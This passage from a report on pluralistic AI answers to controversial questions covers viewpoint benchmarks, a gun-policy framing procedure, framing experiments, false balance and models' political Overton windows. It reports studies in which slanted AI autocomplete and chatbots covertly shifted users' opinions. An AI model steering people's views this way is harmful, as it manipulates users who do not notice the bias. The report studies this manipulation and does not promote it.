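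The results on OvertonBench, whose viewpoints come from people, are a better guide. The trained Qwen3 scored 0.428 there, behind GPT-5.4 at 0.441 but ahead of Modular Pluralism at 0.389. The same Qwen3 model scored 0.337 when it was only prompted for several viewpoints, so training raised its score by 27 percent, compared with 73 percent on the researchers' own test. On the political questions, training raised Llama's score from 0.343 to 0.387 and Qwen2.5 3B's only from 0.258 to 0.273.

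Those OvertonBench scores came from a judge model whose instructions Fu and colleagues had changed. The original judge estimated whether a participant would feel that the whole response represented their view, which can favour one-sided answers. The revised judge checks whether at least one clear perspective in the response matches the participant's view. That is a fair way to score an answer with several views, but a match doesn't show that the participant would feel represented.

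The researchers repeated the test with two other scoring models, and the trained models usually still scored higher. In one case, on situations with ten reference perspectives, Modular Pluralism, which combines several models, scored 26.0, while two of the three trained models scored 24.0 and 25.8. The trained models' advantage over this method therefore depends partly on the scorer.

Training Qwen3 took eight high-end graphics processors, but the trained models take little computation to use because only one model has to run. Their summaries are also short, averaging 349 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Llama, compared with 806 when the untrained version was prompted for several viewpoints. These figures exclude the list of perspectives that the trained model writes before each summary, so the actual reduction in length is smaller.

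### An illustrative procedure for gun policy

A developer could combine parts of these methods and use sources to limit what the model makes up. One precedent is *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024), in which a model writes its answer from perspectives retrieved from a collection, and software checks the answer for invented claims and missing perspectives.

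The following procedure is an illustration, not a published method. The last column shows how far researchers have tested each step.

| Step | On gun policy | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose framings from a fixed list | The Policy Frames Codebook suggests rights, crime, security, health, hospital capacity, culture, economics and guns crossing state lines | Partly. Choosing relevant values from a list worked better in VISPA than choosing at random, but nobody has tested this list |
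| 2. Add framings from public discussion | Forum threads and gun owners' writing add tyranny and distrust of the local sheriff | Only for scoring. PluralEval extracts viewpoints from Reddit to evaluate answers, not to write them |
| 3. Merge duplicates | Security and crime become one framing if both blame armed offenders and call for background checks; suicide stays separate | Partly. Qwen3-14B agreed with human labels on 90.5 percent of 100 possible duplicates |
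| 4. Check each framing against a source | Find someone who argues from it, and a separate source for any factual claim | Partly. Researchers have tested software that detects invented claims, but not a check that somebody holds each framing |
| 5. Write the answer and check for omissions | Compare the draft with the approved list | Partly. Modular Pluralism tested the writing, and about half of the comments were lost |

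The fourth step needs to check whether a framing's claims are true separately from whether people use it, because a common framing can rest on a false claim. "Gun sales rise when politicians propose new laws" may be true, but it belongs in the answer as a framing only if somebody uses it to argue about what the law should be.

Searching for sources won't automatically turn up a range of framings. *DIVERGE* (2026), which deals with open-ended questions, reports unsatisfactory results from simply adding prompts for diversity to a system that retrieves documents. In the gun example, a general search might return ten articles about the same shooting. Searching for each candidate framing separately would probably work better.

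The finished answer could be fairly short:

> People often disagree about gun laws because they start from different concerns. Many gun owners see owning a gun as a constitutional right and object to having to justify it. Some also see private arms as a safeguard against tyranny. People who focus on crime disagree about whether licensing would stop traffickers or mainly burden law-abiding owners. Those most worried about suicide may care more about safe storage and waiting periods. In some families, hunting is part of how parents raise their children, and new rules can feel like an attack on that way of life.

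This answer includes five framings in about 90 words and gives both stances on the crime framing. A model asked only for pros and cons could easily have left out suicide and hunting.

The developer could carry out the first four steps in advance for each major issue and have people check the list, so the model would only have to write the answer when a user asks. That would be too slow for a new controversy, and the list would need updating as the debate changed. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. A good test would compare its answers with those from a one-line request for several framings. The judges should be people who hold each view, rather than the model that merged the list.

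## How readers respond to competing framings, and which ones to leave out

An answer that presents five framings of the gun debate is worth writing only if it helps readers. Political scientists began testing how people respond to opposing frames well before chatbots existed. Most earlier framing experiments had shown each participant a single frame, but people rarely encounter only one in politics because opponents respond with their own.

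### Experiments with opposing frames

Sniderman and Theriault (2004) made this criticism in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* and tested it with survey experiments. One survey asked whether a hate group should be free to hold a rally. 85 percent of respondents were in favour when the question mentioned the importance of free speech, compared with 45 percent when it mentioned the risk of violence. Another experiment asked about government spending on the poor, framed either as a way to help people get ahead or as a cause of higher taxes. Respondents who heard both frames tended to choose the side that fitted their general political principles, whereas hearing only one frame pulled many people away from that side.

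The benefit of presenting both framings may not show up in average opinion. Suppose 50 readers care most about liberty and 50 care most about safety. After an answer that discusses guns only as a right, 45 of the liberty group and 25 of the safety group oppose licensing. After an answer that discusses only crime, 25 of the liberty group and 5 of the safety group oppose it. After an answer with both framings, 42 and 8 do. Total opposition is 70 percent after the first answer, 30 percent after the second and 50 percent after the third. The number of readers whose position fits their own priority is 70 after either single-framing answer and 84 after the answer with both.

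The experiments show that competing frames protect people from being swayed by a single presentation, but not that people reason better. A reader whose final view matches their principles may have weighed both considerations, or may have ignored the arguments and fallen back on party loyalty. Whether competing frames help therefore depends on whether an answer is meant to protect readers from one-sided framing or to improve their reasoning.

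In *Political Preference Formation*, Druckman (2004) studied equivalence frames, such as the disease problem worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost. Some participants saw one wording and then the opposite one. Others discussed the problem in small groups, either with people who had seen the same wording or with people who had seen the other. The usual framing effects largely disappeared after the opposite wording or a mixed discussion. This is encouraging, but equivalence frames should be the easiest kind to undo, because a reader who sees both wordings can see that they describe the same outcome. Someone who reads about suicide and then about constitutional rights can't reconcile the two framings that way.

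In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested emphasis frames on two issues, a rally by an extremist group and a proposal to manage urban growth. They first had people other than the participants rate how persuasive various arguments were. For urban growth, the strong frames were preserving open space (in favour) and economic costs (against). The weak ones were building a sense of community (in favour) and doubts about whether voters were competent to decide (against). Participants then read different combinations of frames, in which one side might have a stronger frame or repeat its frame more often.

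Competition between frames changed the influence of framing but did not remove it. A frame's strength mattered more than how often it was repeated. Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out, while a strong frame usually beat a weak one. A weak frame could even push people towards the other side.

A model that Chong and Druckman use elsewhere in their work helps explain why. A person's attitude to a policy is

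A = Σ vᵢ wᵢ,

where *vᵢ* is how good or bad the policy looks on consideration *i*, and *wᵢ* is the weight the person gives that consideration. The weights add up to 1. Framing mainly changes the weights. Suppose a reader rates gun licensing at +4 for preventing suicides and −3 for burdening a right:

| Answer | Weight on suicide | Weight on rights | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health framing only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
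| Rights framing only | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Both, argued equally well | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both, with a poor rights argument | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

The last answer covers both framings but leaves the reader close to where the health framing alone would. If the poor argument backfired and cut the weight on rights to 0.1, the attitude would rise to 3.3, and leaving out the rights framing would have been better for the rights side. Both of the last two answers would still get full marks for coverage. A developer therefore has to check that the answer presents each framing in a version its supporters would choose, which is something Anthropic asks Claude to do.

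But a persuasive frame isn't necessarily sound. Chong and Druckman measured a frame's strength by how convincing people found it, so a vivid but misleading argument could count as strong. If a model presented every framing in its most persuasive form, readers might favor the one with the best slogans.

The effect of competing messages also depends on their timing. In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) found that competing messages cancelled each other out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about the messages tended instead to stick with what they had read first. This is a reason for a chatbot to put several framings in one answer. If a model discussed guns as a health issue on Monday and as a rights issue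 the following month, it would vary its framings, but its user might adopt each one in turn.

All these studies used short survey questions or articles, usually with one or two considerations on each side. They don't show how readers respond to an answer with five framings, some of which belong to neither side.

### What AI text does to opinions

Some of the best evidence on AI text comes from studies of writing assistants. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in *Science Advances*. Dolan (2026) describes the design in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

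In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help. A second group received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Afterwards, the people who received suggestions were nearly half a point on a five-point scale closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

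The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers measured opinions weeks in advance, so they could track how each person's opinion changed. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not move. The AI's side was liberal on some topics and conservative on others.

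Few people noticed the bias in the AI's suggestions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but "nothing helped", co-author Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

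This is a problem for any method that relies on readers to report slant. If users can't tell when an assistant has given them only one side, a high approval rating may mean that the answer was balanced or that they didn't notice what it left out. Surveys such as Stray's are less prone to this problem because they include people on both sides, and supporters of the omitted side are more likely to notice the omission.

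The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words. That suggests exposure is enough, but this comparison is weaker than the main one. The researchers assigned people to the assistant at random, but participants chose whether to accept its words, so those who declined may have differed from the control group from the start.

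A single suggestion can contain both a stance and a framing. When a participant began a sentence on the death penalty with "In my view", the suggested ending called for abolition on the ground that the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. That ending takes a position and also treats the death penalty as a constitutional issue rather than one of deterrence, cost or wrongful convictions. The experiments can't separate the influence of the stance from that of the framing. A test of framing alone would hold the stance constant and vary the reason.

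Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to show why opinions shifted. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written or inferred their opinions from it, or the AI's arguments may have come to mind more easily. An assistant that also raised other framings should reduce the effect if the cause was that the AI's arguments came to mind more easily. If people were matching their opinions to their essays, other framings would help only if they changed what people wrote. The experiments measured opinions only in the short term.

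Conversation can have a similar influence. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and co-workers had people discuss political questions with a liberal, conservative or unslanted model. They report that participants who talked with a slanted model tended to adopt its slant, even when it conflicted with their own party's views.

Both studies measure the effect of a one-sided AI against no AI or an unslanted one, but neither was designed to compare a one-sided answer with one that sets out several framings. For guns, researchers could randomly assign people to an answer that discusses only crime and supports licensing, one that gives both sides of the crime argument, or the five-framing answer. Besides changes in opinion, they should measure outcomes such as whether readers' positions fit the priorities they stated a week earlier, and whether readers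 can explain an opponent's reasons in terms the opponent would accept. The five-framing answer might do best on both of those outcomes, but the older experiments don't guarantee it.

### When presenting both sides misleads

Presenting more framings can also leave readers worse informed. False balance makes a settled question look open, and this effect has appeared in experiments even when every quotation was accurate.

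In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four articles. One presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one presented only claims against it, one presented only claims for it, and one covered an unrelated topic. Scientists have found no such link. Readers of the two-sided article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. This belief partly explained their lower certainty.

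Reporting how many experts hold each view may not be enough for a model to avoid this. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed all participants a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some also read comments from one expert on each side. Despite having the count, those readers distinguished less clearly between issues on which the experts agreed and issues on which they didn't. They were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy.

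News organisations have made this mistake repeatedly. *A dangerous balancing act* recounts how the BBC Trust criticised the BBC in 2011 for "undue attention to marginal opinion" on climate change, which the Trust blamed on applying the impartiality rules too rigidly. A 2014 follow-up found that the criticism still applied. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, finds the same fault in coverage of a September 2025 announcement, when reporters presented the US president's warnings about the drug and scientists' rebuttals as two equally valid sides.

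*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that around 97 percent of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, while the public thinks the figure is 57 to 67 percent. An assistant that gave climate sceptics a fair paragraph in every answer would tend to widen this already large gap, and would do so for far more people than a television programme reaches.

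*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes an alternative to equal space, in which each position gets weight in proportion to the evidence for it. A broadcaster could invite more defenders of the scientific consensus than deniers, or warn viewers about false balance before a debate. A model could similarly state the consensus first and mention the dissent briefly.

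Warnings have a mixed record. They failed in the autocomplete experiments, and Koehler's counts were not enough. But in the inoculation study, false balance did less damage when readers had first seen either a statement of the scientific consensus or an explanation of the misleading technique. Explaining how a fake expert misleads may work better than saying "this tool is biased" because it gives people something specific to look for, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

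### Separating facts from values on guns

The false-balance experiments concern factual questions on which experts largely agree, but the gun question mixes facts with values, often within one sentence. Before deciding how much space a framing deserves, a developer can separate the part that evidence could settle from the rest.

| Claim in an answer | Evidence could show | Evidence couldn't settle |
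|---|---|---|
| Licensing prevents suicides | Whether suicides fall when a state introduces licensing | How many deaths prevented would justify the burden on owners |
| Licensing violates the Second Amendment | What courts have ruled so far | How broad the right ought to be |
| An armed public deters tyranny | How governments have treated armed and unarmed populations | Whether citizens should be able to resist a government by force |
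| New rules threaten a hunting tradition | Whether fewer people hunt after such rules | What the tradition is worth |

In the middle column, a model should report the weight of the evidence and say where researchers disagree. Giving equal space to a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one would be false balance. In the last column, there is no expert consensus for readers to misjudge, so the experiments give no reason to leave anything out.

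A false claim therefore doesn't always disqualify the framing it appears in. One test is to remove the claim and see what remains. Suppose a gun owner opposes a licensing bill because he believes it orders the police to collect every handgun, which it doesn't. After correcting this, the model can still include his worry that a list of owners would make confiscation easier in future. Suppose someone else opposes the bill only because she believes the government staged a particular school shooting. Her objection has no other basis, so it doesn't belong among the framings, though the model could explain that the claim is false if she asks about it.

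The two columns are not completely separate, because values affect which facts people collect. A researcher who counts gun deaths and one who counts the times an owner scared off an intruder may both do careful work, but they framed the issue before gathering any data. If a model ranked framings by the amount of published evidence, it would favour those with outcomes that are easy to count. Framings based on health or crime would rank well. Those based on rights or culture would look unsupported, even though few people who defend a right think the case for it depends on statistics. Evidence should determine how a model treats a factual claim, but not how many words it gives the whole framing.

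### Two meanings of "reasonable"

Separating facts from values also helps with applying Overton pluralism, which counts an answer as reasonable if it has either suggestive evidence or substantial public support. The idea that climate scientists are deeply divided would qualify on public support alone, and a promising but little-known proposal for safer gun storage might qualify on evidence alone.

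Including any framing that has either evidence or public support lets in popular falsehoods. Requiring both excludes the storage proposal and most other new ideas. It makes more sense to judge factual claims by evidence, however many people believe them, and to use public support as a guide for values, since an answer can't include every moral view anyone has ever held.

A popularity threshold for framings helps to preserve current opinion. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that pluralistic methods still decide which perspectives are "in bounds" or follow the apparent distribution of public opinion, and may therefore silence marginalised views. For example, a pacifist who thinks that nobody, including the police, should carry a gun has made no factual error, but she belongs to such a small minority that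 a survey of 60 people would probably miss her. If every assistant left her view out, people who had never met a pacifist might not learn that the position exists, and it would have less chance of winning supporters.

The opposite worry is that without a boundary, a model would present falsehoods as perspectives. Someone who wants a claim included could call it a marginalised view, and people promoting a fake cure have as much reason to do that as people whose views have been unfairly ignored.

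Including a false claim can do more harm than including an unpopular value. Most readers lose only a few seconds reading a sentence about an unpopular value, but a false claim about a drug could lead someone to stop taking medicine they need. Models therefore have reason to be stricter about which factual claims they include than about which values. A short answer about guns may still have no room for the pacifist position, but the model could mention that other positions exist and describe them if the user asks.

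This rule doesn't exclude everything a developer would want to exclude. The view that one ethnic group should lose its right to own guns could rest on hatred alone, without any factual claim to correct. A developer who leaves it out is relying on a moral judgement, such as the belief that everyone has equal rights. That judgement is easy to defend, but presenting it as a finding about evidence would mislead people and make it harder for them to question the less obvious cases.

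Some groups may also prefer to be left out. Ziems and colleagues note that many communities, particularly indigenous groups, don't want developers to collect their opinions to train AI systems. The researchers argue that developers should respect a group's right to opt out of representation entirely. For example, an indigenous community with its own hunting traditions might object to a chatbot explaining what guns mean to its members. The model could then direct users to what the community has published instead of writing a paragraph on its behalf, though this would slightly lower its coverage score.

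Ziems and colleagues also want researchers to measure how different pluralistic methods affect opinion formation and marginalisation. The argument about boundaries has so far been mostly theoretical.

### The boundaries models already have

Developers can't avoid having some boundary on what a model will argue. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) mapped the political Overton windows of 27 models, the newest of which was GPT-5-mini. Here the term means the range of positions a model will argue for, not the set of reasonable answers.

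The two researchers had each model write a short essay on each of the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, because models refuse this less often than they refuse to say whether they agree. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated each essay from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" or marked it as a refusal. On 248 essays that the researchers had also judged, its ratings matched theirs well (a kappa of 0.81). Each model wrote once without a role, which gave its default position, and then in eight extreme roles, such as an economically left-wing authoritarian. The resulting points on the compass outlined the model's window, and the window's size is the share of the compass it covers.

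The share of the political compass that each model covered ranged from 0.3 percent for Claude 2.1 to 67.5 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and only eight of the 27 models covered more than half. Most would argue for strongly left-wing and socially liberal positions, but few would argue for extreme authoritarian positions or combine right-wing economics with strongly liberal social views. Americans usually call that last combination libertarian, and it is a familiar source of arguments against gun laws.

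The windows have grown over time, while the default positions have often moved away from the centre:

| Model | Default, economic (left is negative) | Default, social (liberal is negative) | Window size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −3.0 | −6.4 | 23.6% |
| GPT-4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 45.1% |
| GPT-4o | −0.4 | −3.2 | 56.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | −6.2 | −6.3 | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 | −2.0 | −1.2 | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 | −4.6 | −4.6 | 14.8% |
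| Llama 4 | −6.4 | −4.7 | 50.6% |

GPT-5-mini would argue for a slightly wider range of positions than GPT-4o, but its answers to users who didn't ask for a particular position were much further from the centre. The range a model can produce on request therefore doesn't reliably show the range its users see.

A small window can have several causes. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi suggest that providers may consider the missing positions too radical, but they also describe models as "unwilling or unable" to argue for them. A small or old model may be unable to play a role even if nobody has forbidden it. In Zhao and colleagues' test, small models barely changed their answers when a prompt named a political group. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi also didn't compare the models with people writing in the same roles, so nobody knows how much of the compass a willing and skilled writer would cover.

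The measure also penalises balance. If a model responded to every role with an essay that set out both sides fairly, the rater would mark every essay neutral, so all the points would fall in the same place and the window size would be zero. Window size therefore measures how far a user can steer a model, but it is a poor measure of how many views a single answer contains. DeepSeek-R1's 1.3 percent could reflect heavy restrictions, a tendency to hedge, or both.

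Even with these doubts, a filter for truth or popularity doesn't easily explain the pattern. A position on the compass combines dozens of opinions, many of them about values, and economically right-wing, socially liberal views are neither obscure nor refuted. The boundaries don't seem to come from a considered judgement about which views are reasonable.

A developer could explicitly decide some of what is now left to accident. For each major issue, it could publish the framings it considered, the ones it left out and the reason for each omission: the framing rested on a false claim and had nothing left once that was corrected, it threatened other people's rights, a group asked for it to be left out, or there wasn't enough space. A libertarian who saw that her argument against gun licensing was omitted for lack of space could then dispute the decision, which she can't do when a model just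 never mentions the argument.
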